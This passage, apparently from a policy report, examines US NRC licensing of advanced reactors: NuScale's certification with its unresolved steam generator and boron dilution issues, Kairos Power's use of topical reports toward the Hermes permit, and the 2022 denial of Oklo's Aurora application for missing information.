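The NRC staff had set themselves 42 months for the technical review. They docketed the application in March 2017 and issued the final safety evaluation in August 2020. They narrowly met the schedule, partly by leaving three questions about the design unanswered.

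The first was about radiation shielding. Large pipes and ventilation ducts pass through the wall between each module's bay and a gallery where steam pipes run, but NuScale had calculated the radiation beyond the wall as if it were solid. Without details of the openings, the NRC could not confirm that doses to workers would stay within the limits NuScale had specified.

The second was about gas monitoring after a severe accident. To check for hydrogen, operators would draw gas out of the containment through outside piping, which might leak radioactive gas. If it did, someone would have to close a valve by hand, and nobody had worked out how much radiation there would be beside it.

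The steam generators posed a harder problem. In an ordinary pressurized water reactor, hot water from the core runs inside the steam generator tubes and water boils around them. In NuScale's design, water boils inside long coiled tubes, where the flow can surge back and forth (density wave oscillations). NuScale fitted a flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube. In one version of its application, it claimed that the restrictors would preclude the oscillations. In the next, it claimed only that they would reduce the oscillations to acceptable limits, and later that they would reduce the potential for oscillations.

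The staff had already relied on the earlier claims in an advance version of their safety evaluation. They then noticed that NuScale had tested restrictors only with steady forward flow, and had not validated its computer code for predicting the oscillations. A broken restrictor could damage several tubes at once and interfere with natural circulation and emergency cooling. NuScale's accident analysis did not cover that event.

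The certification rule leaves all three problems unresolved, so they do not receive issue finality. A company that applies for a combined license must supply the missing design information. For the steam generators, this includes a method for predicting the oscillations and evidence that the equipment can withstand them. The NRC justified the exclusions by arguing that each problem was isolated and that a later applicant could solve it without affecting safety or standardization.

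That argument is easier to accept for an opening in a wall than for the steam generators, which every module needs to run. In March 2020, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) wrote in a letter, *NuScale Area of Focus*, that NuScale had not sufficiently validated the steam generators. Its final letter, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), supported certification with the three exclusions. Some members dissented because they thought NuScale should have finished the steam generator work first.

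Outsiders are still better off under the exclusions than they were under the AP1000's design acceptance criteria, because an opponent could challenge the steam generator design itself when someone applied for a license. The disadvantage falls on the buyer, which pays for a certified design but is left with an unsolved engineering problem.

### The problem the committee found

Boron dissolved in the cooling water of pressurized water reactors helps control the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind. After some accidents in a NuScale module, steam would condense into nearly pure water in the downcomer, the ring-shaped space around the central channel through which hot water rises. If something then pushed this water into the core, the chain reaction could restart quickly enough to damage the fuel.

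NRC engineers had examined NuScale's work on boron in October 2019, including test data on how boron mixes in boiling water. The danger in the downcomer became prominent only after advisory committee meetings. NuScale recorded the error in an internal condition report on 27 February 2020, nearly 12 years after the talks began and six months before the NRC staff finished their safety evaluation. An NRC supervisor who later reviewed the episode agreed that NuScale had identified the problem late.

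In *NuScale Areas of Focus* (1 June 2020), the ACRS wrote that it "cannot reach a final conclusion on the safety of the NuScale design" while the problem remained unresolved. NuScale changed the settings that trigger emergency cooling and added holes in the wall of the central channel so that water containing boron could reach the downcomer. At the end of July the committee accepted that these changes worked until the emergency valves opened. After that, the water level would fall below the holes, and the boron concentration in the downcomer could drop too low within a few hours. An operator trying to restore normal cooling might then cause the accident.

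The committee nevertheless supported certification, because a future license applicant would have to write the operating procedures. It asked to review them.

One NRC engineer thought the agency was moving too fast. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, explained why he formally refused to concur with the staff's findings. He estimated that the chance of core damage could be between 3.3 in 10 million and 3.3 in 100,000. NuScale's figure was 3 in 10 billion per module per year of operation. Even Lu's highest estimate would have met the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but it would have removed most of the safety margin NuScale claimed.

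His supervisor replied that the worst sequences required operators to take several deliberate but mistaken steps. NRC researchers had examined these sequences separately and thought the dangerous conditions highly unlikely. The staff therefore dealt with them in the risk assessment rather than in the standard accident analysis, which would have required NuScale to show that the plant could withstand them.

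*Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, by ACRS member March-Leuba (2020), described three ways that restoring the water level might sweep water without boron into the core. He believed that neither NuScale nor the staff had evaluated most such scenarios. He thought the analysis could reasonably wait until engineers had designed the rest of the plant, but that the NRC should not issue a combined license without it. In November the ACRS (2020) formally disagreed with parts of the staff's response and deferred the dispute to a future license application.

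The certification rule lists boron among the issues resolved during the review, so the rule has no exclusion for boron like the one for the steam generators. A license applicant would still need operating procedures and an updated risk assessment, and the committee intended to raise the boron issue then.

Unlike the block valve problem, the boron dilution problem did not depend on unfinished equipment. Nuclear engineers already knew about boron dilution in larger pressurized water reactors, and March-Leuba cited a compendium of such cases from November 2000. NuScale and the NRC could have found the problem during the early talks if they had followed an accident through to recovery. The committee found it by studying safety questions that spanned several chapters of the application. The staff had divided those chapters among specialists, so more years of the same meetings might not have helped.

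### A larger reactor by a shorter route

In July 2020, weeks before NRC staff completed the safety evaluation, NuScale asked for a standard design approval of the same 50-megawatt design. The NRC granted it in September. According to the NRC's *Application Documents for the NuScale US600 Design*, the approval is valid for 15 years and could be updated if the certification rulemaking changed the design.

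The NRC gave the same reactor both kinds of approval based on one technical review. The staff could issue the design approval within weeks, but the rulemaking for the certification lasted until January 2023, more than two years later. The staff normally do not review an approved design again without new evidence, so a design approval gives a buyer much of the practical benefit of certification, though it is less final.

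By February 2021 NuScale was already planning to submit another design. It had increased each module's output from 50 to 77 megawatts and reduced the standard plant to six modules. Producing more electricity from nearly the same equipment would lower the cost per unit of power. The company's first customer, a group of utilities in Utah, wanted the larger version, so the certification covered a reactor that NuScale no longer expected to sell first.

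NuScale sought only a standard design approval for the new version. A second rulemaking could have added years, and the Utah group needed an approved design to cite in its own license application.

Before NuScale filed its second application, NRC staff read a draft and sent the company their observations. The significant topics the NRC (2022) listed included density wave oscillations and the analysis of accidents in which the reactor loses cooling water. NuScale could reuse the basic layout, much of its earlier testing and many of its methods, but it had to repeat safety calculations because each module would produce over 50 percent more heat. The larger design also stores boron inside the containment, where it can dissolve into water returning to the core after an accident.

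| | 50-megawatt design: certification | 50-megawatt design: design approval | 77-megawatt design: design approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application filed | December 2016 | July 2020 | Around 1 January 2023 |
| NRC staff docketed it | March 2017 | Used the certification review | July 2023 |
| Approval | January 2023 | September 2020 | May 2025 |

The second technical review took 22 months from docketing, compared with 41 for the first. It was probably faster in large part because the staff already knew how the reactor worked and where its difficulties lay. If so, the first formal review prepared the staff for the second better than the eight years of talks had prepared them for the first.

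### The cancelled project in Utah

The Utah group, Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, supplies town-owned utilities and planned to build the first NuScale plant at a federal laboratory in Idaho. McGough (2014), a NuScale executive, told Congress that the company had to be ready for commercial operation in 2024 to meet its customers' needs. He called the time and process of NRC licensing one of the largest remaining risks. When NuScale applied for certification, the group's target was the end of 2026.

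In January 2023, the month the NRC certified the smaller design, NuScale and the group raised the target price of the plant's electricity from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The estimated construction cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. They blamed higher interest rates and rising prices for materials such as steel. Too few towns agreed to buy the power, and NuScale and the group cancelled the project that November.

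The NRC had not rejected anything, since the group had not yet applied for a combined license and the staff had docketed the 77-megawatt design less than four months earlier. The $500 million that NuScale attributed to its first application was a large expense for a company with no plants to sell power from, but it was only an eighth of the increase in the construction estimate.

Regulation may still have contributed indirectly. A plant ordered several years earlier might have escaped some of the inflation, and NuScale had to seek a new approval when it changed the module's output. But the company filed its first application six years later than originally planned, and the NRC's formal review did not cause that delay. During those years, NuScale lost its main investor and was still changing the reactor. The NRC approved the larger reactor in May 2025, 18 months after the project that most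 needed the approval had ended.

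## Kairos Power's Hermes: settling methods before the application

Kairos Power, a company in Alameda, California, opened pre-application talks with the NRC in November 2018 and applied to build a test reactor less than three years later. In between, it asked the agency for formal decisions on separate subjects, such as which safety requirements should apply to its design and how to calculate the radioactive material an accident could release. The NRC approved construction of the test reactor, called Hermes, in December 2023. It was the first reactor not cooled by water to be approved for construction in the United States in more than 50 years.

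Hermes, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, will produce up to 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. It will test the design that Kairos hopes to sell as a power plant. Molten fluoride salt flows past fuel pebbles about the size of golf balls, which contain TRISO particles, grains of uranium fuel inside several protective coatings. Kairos relies mainly on those coatings, instead of a thick containment building, to hold in radioactive material during an accident. Kairos needed to know early which of the NRC's rules for water-cooled reactors applied to this design.

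### Five kinds of early contact

A developer can approach the NRC in several ways before it applies, and only a topical report leads to a formal safety finding.

| Instrument | What the developer provides | What the NRC staff return | Does the answer bind the staff? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory engagement plan | A schedule of planned meetings and documents | Comments, and staff assigned to the work | No | The developer updates it as plans change |
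| Meeting | Slides or draft documents | Questions, comments and a written summary | No | A day or less, with the summary some weeks later |
| White paper | A proposed approach and specific questions | Written or spoken observations | No | Usually three to four months |
| Topical report | A complete account of one safety subject | A safety evaluation with limits and conditions | Yes in practice, if the application meets the conditions | From under 18 months to about three and a half years in three Kairos reviews |
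| Readiness assessment | A draft of the application | Written observations on gaps | No | Staff try to schedule it at least six months before filing |

No rule requires developers to write a regulatory engagement plan, but the NRC's *Regulatory Engagement Plan* encourages it because a plan helps the agency assign staff in time. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Development of a Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2018), a working draft, suggests that developers also warn NRC staff about anything that could complicate the review, such as an untested licensing route, a feature that nobody has built before, a conflict with NRC policy, or a tight budget. The institute hoped such plans would record agreements between developers and the NRC, but these agreements are not binding.

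Meetings are normally open to the public. The staff can close all or part of a meeting to protect trade secrets or security information, and they sometimes discuss schedules in private. A meeting lets a developer change a document before the formal review begins. *Summary of November 7, 2018, Public Meeting to Discuss Kairos Power Topical* (Magruder, 2018) records that Kairos presented two draft topical reports and promised to consider the staff's comments before submitting them. The company said it wanted to resolve issues in pre-application talks whenever possible.

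A white paper lets a developer test an idea before doing all the work needed to defend it. Under the NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers and Technical Reports*, the developer can request a certain number of staff hours and choose to receive comments in a public meeting, a letter or both. Often the staff send draft comments, discuss them with the developer in public, and then issue a final version. The developer cannot cite these comments as approval in a later application. The staff will not choose between two approaches for a developer, because a regulator should not act as the developer's consultant.

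The staff try to stay within the number of review hours a developer requests, so their comments after a short review may miss problems that a longer one would have found. Developers can also submit technical reports, which contain test data or other detail too bulky for the application. The staff give the same kind of nonbinding comments on reports submitted before an application.

The NRC's *Pre-Application Topical Reports* calls for a topical report to give complete information on a specific safety subject that the staff can evaluate without a particular license application. It says developers should meet the staff three to six months before submitting one. After submission, the staff check that the report contains enough information to review, then set a schedule. Once they approve it, they don't review the subject again for any application that meets the limits and conditions in their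 safety evaluation. An application can also cite a topical report that is still under review, but the staff must approve the report before the NRC issues the permit or license.

A readiness assessment comes last, when most of the application exists in draft. The NRC's *Preapplication Engagement to Optimize Application Reviews*, an early draft of a staff paper, describes how the staff use it to look for missing information and major problems that earlier talks did not reveal, and to learn about unfamiliar features. A good result does not guarantee that they will docket the application.

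### What early contact costs

Under 10 CFR Part 170, the developer normally pays by the hour for staff time on these reviews, though the NRC can grant exemptions case by case. The full rate for fiscal year 2025 was $318 an hour. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which Congress passed to speed up nuclear licensing, required the NRC to charge advanced reactor developers a lower rate, both before and after they apply, from 1 October 2025. The NRC set the first reduced rate at $148 an hour by leaving out most of the agency's overhead.

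A typical white paper takes 100 to 150 hours of staff time, which costs about $32,000 to $48,000 at the full rate and about $15,000 to $22,000 at the reduced rate. Both are far below the $12 million in NRC fees that NuScale's early talks cost. Topical reports take more hours to review, and the staff give the developer an estimate once they accept a report.

The developer must also pay for the engineering behind each document, though the government sometimes helps. Kairos developed its method for estimating accidental releases with a cost-shared award from the Department of Energy, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC 'indicates acceptance' of Kairos safety evaluation*. The department was therefore helping to pay for a document that the NRC, another federal agency, would then judge.

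### From encouragement to a shorter schedule

In a 2008 policy statement on advanced reactors, the commissioners encouraged "the earliest possible interaction of applicants, vendors, other government agencies, and the NRC". They wanted developers to learn early which requirements would apply and the public to receive a timely, independent assessment of new designs. The statement imposed no obligations on developers and offered them no specific reward.

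Congress went further in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019. The act required the NRC to use topical reports, standard design approvals and other tools to divide the licensing of advanced reactors into stages. The agency also had to set standard schedules and look for ways to make reviews faster, cheaper and more predictable.

The staff turned this into an offer in the NRC's *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021). A developer that completed a list of early work would get a review schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one. The list called for topical reports or similar submissions on seven subjects:

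- the principal design criteria, which are the plant's basic safety requirements;
- the choice of accidents to analyze, and of equipment important enough for special treatment;
- fuel testing;
- the estimation of radioactive releases;
- quality assurance;
- the protection of sensitive security information;
- the methods and computer programs for analyzing accidents.

Developers were to raise other subjects in meetings, audits or white papers. They were supposed to let the staff examine an outside review of their risk assessment, identify rules they wanted exemptions from, and raise any question the commissioners might have to decide.

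The offer depended on the developer answering questions on time and keeping the design stable. The staff became more cautious as they revised the paper. In the earlier draft, they promised to check a well-prepared application for completeness in two weeks, but in the May 2021 version they said only that they could do so in as little as two weeks. They had also warned in the earlier draft that major design changes could invalidate approvals they had already given, where the later version mentioned additional review and delay. Neither version was an official NRC position, since the paper had not gone through management or legal review.

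Kairos had already submitted reports on several of these subjects, including design criteria, quality assurance and radioactive releases, before the May 2021 draft appeared, so the paper described a practice that at least one developer was already following. Current guidance is similar and still voluntary. Fetter (2025), in *Overview of best practices and processes for effective engagement with NRC*, recommended engagement plans, readiness assessments and regular contact with NRC staff and managers.

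### One report, from draft to approval

Kairos's topical report on principal design criteria shows what a formal early decision can settle. These criteria define what a plant must be able to do, such as remove heat after shutdown, without specifying the equipment. The NRC's regulations set minimum criteria for water-cooled reactors. For other reactors, those criteria are only guidance. The NRC has published a separate guide for them with three sets of criteria: a general set, one for sodium-cooled reactors, and one for gas-cooled reactors.

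Kairos's design did not fit any of the three sets of criteria. Its fuel was a type used in gas-cooled reactors, but its coolant, like sodium, was a hot liquid at low pressure. The company therefore compared each criterion with its design, adopted those that fitted, and rewrote or dropped others.

Kairos submitted its report, *Principal Design Criteria for the Kairos Power Fluoride Salt-Cooled, High Temperature Reactor* (Hastings, 2018), to the NRC on 21 December 2018, six weeks after the November meeting. The company planned on a 12-month review. It asked the NRC to approve the criteria for any future applicant with the same reactor type, provided the design's main features stayed the same.

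The staff accepted the report for review in March 2019. *NRC Preliminary Comments on Kairos Power PDC Topical Report* (Magruder, 2019), sent to Kairos on 23 May, contained 17 numbered comments, many with several questions. Some asked for clearer definitions. For example, Kairos had defined "reactor system" differently in two reports, so the staff could not tell which equipment had to limit radioactive releases. The revised report used "reactor core" instead in the relevant criterion.

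Another comment was about what operators could do in an accident. The NRC's guide required a control room from which they could keep the plant in a safe condition, but Kairos had removed those words and provided only for monitoring. The staff asked how operators without controls would respond to unexpected instrument readings. Kairos's revision restored the guide's language on operator action. Making this change in 2019 meant editing one paragraph, but if the problem had been found later, Kairos might have had to redesign a control room.

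The staff also found a problem in their own guide, which required an "extremely low probability" that the equipment containing the coolant would fail. The NRC had traditionally taken that phrase to mean about one chance in a million per year. Metal under stress slowly deforms at the temperatures Kairos planned to use, and the staff doubted that any advanced reactor could meet that figure. They told Kairos they were reconsidering the wording and would send alternatives.

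Kairos submitted a revised report on 31 July 2019. The staff finished a draft safety evaluation in March 2020 and gave the company 20 working days to point out trade secrets, factual errors and unclear passages (Beasley, 2020, *Draft Safety Evaluation for Kairos Power LLC Topical Report*). The final evaluation followed on 12 June 2020, nearly 18 months after Kairos first submitted the report.

In the draft, the staff accepted 16 criteria unchanged from the guide and 10 more with one change in terminology. They examined 19 larger changes individually. They also let Kairos replace 14 criteria for a conventional containment with one requirement that a set of barriers, mainly the fuel coatings, limit the release of radioactive material.

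This was a major concession to the new design, but the staff made no finding on whether the barriers would work. Kairos had not yet supplied detailed specifications, drawings or calculations. The staff approved what the reactor would have to achieve, and Kairos would have to prove in later applications that the reactor could achieve it.

The draft set four conditions. The most important required any reactor using the criteria to have five features:

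- a chemically stable molten fluoride salt as coolant;
- TRISO fuel that, with any other necessary barriers, meets the limits on radioactive releases;
- a second coolant loop whose fluid is compatible with the first and cannot significantly affect its safety;
- coolant at nearly atmospheric pressure;
- the ability to keep the fuel covered with coolant.

If Kairos changed one of these, the criteria might no longer be sufficient. The staff pointed out that Kairos had stated that the salt was stable but had not yet demonstrated it. Another condition limited the use of the report in an application to manufacture reactors, because no one yet knew what such an application would cover. A third dealt with the meaning of "safety-related" equipment.

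Kairos objected to the remaining condition, which would have required the NRC staff to approve how each applicant applied an industry method before anyone relied on the new criteria. Kairos planned to use the method, which the NRC had not yet endorsed, to decide which accidents to analyze and which equipment needed special treatment. In *PDC Topical SE*, Tomkins (2020) asked the staff to require approval only of the method itself and any departures from it. Otherwise, Kairos would have to complete much more of its design before it could use the criteria.

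### From topical report to permit

Kairos submitted its safety report for Hermes on 29 September 2021 and its environmental report a month later. The NRC docketed the application on 29 November. By then the company had submitted 11 topical reports, according to Power Magazine, and the staff had approved some of them. The NRC's *Non-Light-Water Reactor Implementation Action Plan* reports six completed Kairos reviews in 2021 alone.

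The Hermes application used the approved design criteria, so the staff did not have to decide again which general requirements suited a salt-cooled reactor and could concentrate on whether the preliminary design justified construction. Their safety evaluation made findings on both the criteria and the rest of the preliminary design. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported on the application in May 2023. The commissioners held the mandatory hearing on 19 October and approved the permit on 12 December, just over two years after docketing.

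Kairos used the report again for Hermes 2, a later two-reactor project on the same site. The NRC staff compared the Hermes 2 heat transport system with individual criteria from the approved version. They also cited the report when they reviewed Kairos's method for designing and analyzing the reactor core, and again left the question of compliance to a license application. Kairos paid for the criteria review once and has relied on the result in several proceedings.

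Some of the other reports took much longer. In January 2019, Kairos submitted its analysis of which NRC regulations applied to the reactor, and it later revised the analysis four times. The staff were still reviewing it when they docketed the Hermes application, and they finished in mid-2022.

Kairos also postponed some important subjects until after the permit. It submitted its core design method in April 2024, and the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation of Topical Report, "KP-FHR Core Design and Analysis Methodology"* (2025) came almost 20 months later. The two-step Part 50 route allows this order, so the permit alone does not show that Kairos's methods were settled.

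In February 2026 the NRC's *Kairos* listed 15 topical reports, 14 of which the staff had finished reviewing, and just one white paper. Kairos Power clearly preferred answers it could cite, though these took more time because it had to support each report with enough evidence for a formal review.

### Staff who helped shape the design

Early contact could make the NRC's staff less willing to reject a design later. They may have spent years discussing it, suggested changes that the developer adopted, and approved parts of the argument for its safety. If they then found a serious fault, they would have to admit that they had missed it or helped cause it.

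The Kairos record gives this worry some support. Operators and regulators abroad had found some components of advanced reactors difficult to inspect, so the staff recommended that Kairos allow for monitoring as well as inspection. They supplied the wording and explained that it would give the company flexibility if inspection proved impractical. Kairos added the word "monitoring", and the staff found the change acceptable. Although the staff would not have chosen between two designs for Kairos, they helped write this requirement and then approved it.

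The NRC also brought specialists together in one division to review advanced reactors before their developers applied, and the same division reviewed the Hermes application. This was efficient because the engineers already understood the reactor, but it meant that the division doing much of the formal review had already approved some of what the application relied on.

Several of the staff's suggestions, however, made the criteria stricter. Kairos wanted to delete a requirement for extra barriers between coolants that react with each other, because it planned to use compatible salts. The staff recommended keeping the requirement and proving later that the salts were compatible, and the approved approach did this. A regulator that refused to comment on draft requirements would leave the developer to build on weak ones until the formal review, though it might look more independent.

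The staff also changed their minds in Kairos's favor. In May 2019 they argued that several criteria for the second coolant loop in sodium-cooled reactors should apply to Kairos too, since a sudden break or a rise in pressure could matter even without sodium. By March 2020 they agreed that these criteria were unnecessary, but made their approval conditional on the loop having the properties Kairos described. The episode shows how hard it would be for outsiders to tell whether a staff member has been persuaded or has grown attached to a project. It does not show that the staff had become too close to Kairos, which may have had the better argument.

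The best protection is that the staff's approvals are narrow. In 2020 they found only that a set of requirements was suitable for a reactor with certain features, so they could still reject the reactor for failing to meet them. If they had found that the reactor was safe, they would have had a strong reason to defend that finding in 2023. The protection is weaker for approved calculation methods, because an error in one could affect every result that depends on it.

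The advisory committee offers a second opinion, and at NuScale it pressed the problem of boron dilution. But it also takes part in early reviews. Committee members heard presentations on Kairos's topical reports before the company applied for its permit, and in the 2021 paper, the staff expected such meetings to leave the committee with fewer issues to consider later. For Hermes, the commissioners still examined the staff's work at the mandatory hearing. The NRC ended that check in June 2026, so new applicants will not face it.

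### What the public can see

In its 2008 policy, the NRC promised the public an early assessment of new reactors, but much of the early discussion concerns information that developers want to keep from competitors. The November 2018 meeting with Kairos began in public and continued in a closed session. A member of the public asked when Kairos would submit its reports, and the company said it would discuss timing in the closed session.

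Almost all of the meeting's listed attendees were from Kairos, the NRC or a national laboratory. The others came from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the reactor developer Oklo, an equipment supplier and an energy news service. No environmental or community group appears on the list, and opening a meeting on design criteria to the public does little to help people who have no engineer to send.

The rules favor disclosure. A developer that wants to protect part of a document must explain why, and usually has to supply a public copy with only those passages removed. The staff can refuse a request to withhold a whole page to protect a few numbers. The public version of Kairos's design criteria report had 78 pages and described the coolant, but left out part of the coolant's specification. A reader could still follow the argument about which safety requirements should apply.

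The drafts were harder for outsiders to see. Beasley's letter of March 2020 was public, but the NRC withheld the enclosed draft evaluation because it might contain proprietary information. Kairos replied four weeks later that the draft contained none. During those weeks, Kairos could ask for changes to the conditions that would bind it, but nobody outside could argue for stricter ones. The NRC promised to explain in the final evaluation how it had dealt with Kairos's comments, which makes the exchange easier to examine afterwards but doesn't give outsiders an equal chance to influence the result.

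Outsiders can also speak at advisory committee meetings. At a subcommittee meeting on Kairos's method for choosing which accidents to analyze, the NRC invited presentations from "any other interested persons" as well as the company and the staff. Outside speakers can raise a problem before the staff approve a report, but they have no right to an answer or a ruling.

Outsiders cannot demand a contested hearing on a topical report until someone cites it in an application, and by then the staff will normally treat the subject as closed. A licensing board may still consider a properly supported challenge, because the staff's approval is not a regulation. Nobody contested the Hermes permit, so no opponent has tested how much Kairos's early approvals would weigh against such a challenge.

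## Oklo's Aurora: an application denied for missing information

Oklo, a California startup, began formal pre-application work with the NRC in 2016, two years before Kairos did, and applied for a combined license on 11 March 2020. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 without deciding whether the reactor was safe. Oklo had discussed many parts of its design with the staff, but it filed before they had approved its method for identifying the worst accident that could happen and the equipment that would have to work if it did.

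Oklo planned to build the reactor, called Aurora, at Idaho National Laboratory. It would produce 1.5 megawatts of electricity, about 3 percent of the output of NuScale's first module. Heat pipes, sealed tubes that move heat without pumps, would cool its metal fuel. Oklo (2020) calculated that after 20 years the core would contain less than 0.5 percent as much fission product material (the radioactive remains of split atoms) as a large conventional reactor. Oklo wanted to run the plant without licensed operators, an off-site emergency plan or the usual cybersecurity measures. The people on site would have one control, for shutting the reactor down.

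### What the early talks left open

The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) calls Oklo's pre-application contact "very limited", but also lists meetings on the core, risk analysis, design criteria, security, emergency planning and radiation protection. The NRC's *Summary of December 17-18, 2019, Meeting* records two days of talks on Oklo's safety argument less than three months before the company filed its application. The staff's main complaint was that Oklo had not incorporated their comments in the application and had later changed the design in ways that made some of the discussions less relevant.

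For example, Oklo had taken part in a trial of the industry method that Kairos planned to use for selecting accidents and classifying equipment, but it then based its application on its own method. That choice is more understandable because the NRC did not endorse the industry method until June 2020, three months after Oklo filed. Still, Oklo had replaced a method the staff knew with one they had not approved.

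Oklo (2020) described the talks more favorably in a December letter. It wrote that a substantial part of its approach came from pre-application discussions, and that an application structure it tested with the NRC in 2018 became the basis for the actual application. Both accounts can be true, because the staff could help Oklo decide how to organize an application without accepting the analysis inside it.

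### Docketed with gaps

When NRC staff find large gaps in a new application, they usually refuse to docket it and tell the applicant what is missing. They made an exception for Aurora, docketing the application on 5 June 2020 and splitting the review into two steps. In the first, which they expected to take five months and 2,500 staff hours, Oklo would supply enough information for the staff to plan the second, a full review. That information would cover four subjects: the worst credible accident, the safety classification of equipment, the scope of Oklo's quality assurance program, and which NRC rules applied.

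When the NRC accepted Oklo's application in June 2020, it said that it had little precedent for judging whether such an application was complete, and that innovation in nuclear power was in the national interest, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC to begin first-of-a-kind licence review*. Accepting the application was generous to Oklo but may not have helped, because a refusal would have made clear that it was not ready. It was the first combined license application that the NRC had ever accepted for an advanced reactor, but 19 months later it still had no review schedule.

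### The two gaps

A developer can simplify its safety analysis by choosing the worst accident that could realistically happen, the maximum credible accident, and showing that the plant would survive it. This works only if the developer has chosen the right accident. Oklo chose a complete loss of normal cooling combined with the failure of one of the three shutdown rods. It calculated that the other two rods would stop the chain reaction and that the remaining heat would pass into the surrounding air without anyone intervening. The fuel would stay more than 500 degrees Celsius below its melting point, and no radioactive material would escape.

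The NRC usually classifies equipment as "safety-related" if the plant relies on it to shut down the reactor or to prevent or limit an accident. Strict quality rules then cover its design, purchase, construction and testing. Oklo (2020) argued that this definition was meant for light water reactors, and proposed to call a feature safety-related only if the plant needed it to keep off-site radiation doses below the limit in the siting rules. It then assumed extreme releases from the fuel, found that none would bring doses close to the limit, and concluded that nothing in the Aurora was safety-related, including the shutdown rods. It would still apply the strictest quality rules to one property of the fuel, its ability to conduct heat.

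The NRC staff sent Oklo written questions in September 2020, and Oklo answered on 30 October. The staff replied on 17 November with a letter, *Oklo Power LLC Extension of Step 1 Technical Review* (2020), explaining why most of the answers were insufficient.

| What the staff asked in September | What Oklo answered in October | What the staff still wanted in November |
|---|---|---|
| Show that you looked thoroughly for events that could start an accident | It pointed to a summary of its method, a spreadsheet of events and an existing chapter, and changed nothing in the application | A systematic search, especially for failures of equipment unique to the Aurora |
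| Define "credible", and justify considering only single failures | An event must be physically possible and have a single initial cause, which may lead to several failures | The criteria for calling a failure impossible, and a reason why one initial cause is enough |
| Does the analysis assume that the metal can around the fuel leaks? | The can does not matter, because the fuel itself holds the fission products | Data showing that the fuel does this |
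| How do you ensure the quality of equipment that shuts down the reactor or limits accidents? | The less strict part of the quality program covers most of it, and none of it is safety-related | A technical basis for concluding that nothing is safety-related |
| How will you design, build and test the backup equipment? | The safety analysis does not rely on it, so the application will not give more detail at this time | Evidence of sufficient rigor, since Oklo had not committed to any industry design or construction standards |

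Oklo did make concessions on another question, promising a new design commitment and three checks on the system that infers the fuel's temperature from heat pipe measurements.

Only evidence could resolve the disagreement about the fuel. Oklo argued that metal fuel traps nearly all of its fission products until about 1 percent of its atoms have split, and that the Aurora's fuel would stay below that level. The staff cited published data from Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, an older government reactor, which appeared to show some release at 1 percent. They said Oklo had to justify its assumption with data, but did not say the assumption was wrong.

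The staff thought that several of Oklo's requested exemptions, including the one from emergency planning, depended on its claim that no radioactive material would escape. Oklo replied that it did not need an off-site emergency plan because the core held too little radioactive material for any accident to require one. It mainly cited the plant's automatic controls to justify running without licensed operators, and a shutdown system that used no digital computers to justify the cybersecurity exemption. The argument about emergency planning is plausible for such a small reactor, but it would have been easier to review if Oklo had based its application on a release of a definite size instead of assuming no release.

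### Two reports without a usable method

In December 2020 Oklo asked the staff to pause the review. In July 2021 Oklo submitted two topical reports, one on the worst credible accident and one that partly dealt with classification. Caroline Cochran, an Oklo founder, hoped other companies would use the methods too, according to Reuters Events' *Oklo methodology reports help clear path for licensing a new generation*.

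Oklo wanted its reports to cover every kind of reactor, which left them too vague to review. On 5 August, in the *Topical Report Completeness Determination*, NRC staff identified five gaps in the accident report. One was that Oklo had not set out the steps an applicant should follow to find everything that could go wrong. *Summary of September 16, 2021, Meeting* (Mazza, 2021) records that the staff again asked for specific steps, not just examples of earlier work. Oklo answered that a generic method might not be able to provide them.

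Oklo revised the accident report, *Maximum Credible Accident Methodology Topical Report* (2021), in October. In the cover letter, the company explained that different reactors might need to apply the method differently, so each applicant would have to justify its own version. Oklo was "confident" that the staff could now begin their review. The staff found that three of the five gaps remained. The report let an applicant use any of the established techniques for identifying hazards, a combination of them, or none, but gave no instructions for an applicant that used none.

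Kairos had also asked for an approval that future applicants could use, but the staff tied Kairos's design criteria to five specific features that anyone could check a reactor against. By contrast, two companies with identical reactors could have followed Oklo's accident report and chosen different worst accidents, and the staff would have had no basis for saying which was right. Even if the staff had approved the report, they would have had to settle the same question again in the license review.

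### Refusal without a safety finding

On 6 January 2022 the staff rejected both topical reports and denied the license application. The NRC's rules allow the director of its reactor office to deny an application when the applicant does not answer a request for information within 30 days or another period the staff set. Andrea Veil, the director, could therefore refuse the license without a vote by the commissioners or showing that the Aurora was dangerous. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again with the missing information. Oklo could also demand a hearing, according to the formal notice, the NRC's *Oklo Aurora Combined License Application* (2022).

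The NRC's power to deny an application for missing information matters because, if the agency had to prove a danger before refusing a license, a company with a weak case might do better by disclosing less. The denial has force because a company cannot build a commercial reactor without a license. An agency that depended on voluntary cooperation could have asked Oklo the same questions for 22 months, but it would have had no license to withhold.

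Both founders told Morning Consult that the denial surprised them. It should not have been a complete surprise, because the staff had described the gaps in June 2020, November 2020 and August 2021, and had warned in September 2021 that some of Oklo's planned revisions looked inadequate.

Oklo's complaints about the earlier review have more substance. In its December 2020 letter, Oklo said it did not receive a plan for the first step until 27 August, nearly three months after docketing. (The staff said they had proposed meetings from early July, but that Oklo was not available until August.) Oklo had also listed 24 subjects on which it thought NRC rules did not apply to its reactor. The audit of that list was a single one-hour meeting that covered only a handful of them. The staff did not discuss security or emergency planning, although these made up about a quarter of the list and Oklo considered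 them critical to making the Aurora profitable.

Oklo also objected that the staff read each rule literally. One safety rule applies only to water-cooled plants, so other kinds of reactor can ignore it under Part 50. But Part 52 refers to the rule without that limit, so under the staff's reading the same reactor would have to seek an exemption. Oklo was right that this makes little sense. Some observers also partly blamed the denial on a regulator with outdated methods, according to Reuters Events' *Oklo’s rejected license application a bump in the road, say founders*.

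However, the staff had closed the question of which rules applied to Aurora in November 2020, and it was not a reason for the denial. Even a more flexible regulator would have needed to know how Oklo had looked for possible accidents.

### Back to the NRC, and around it

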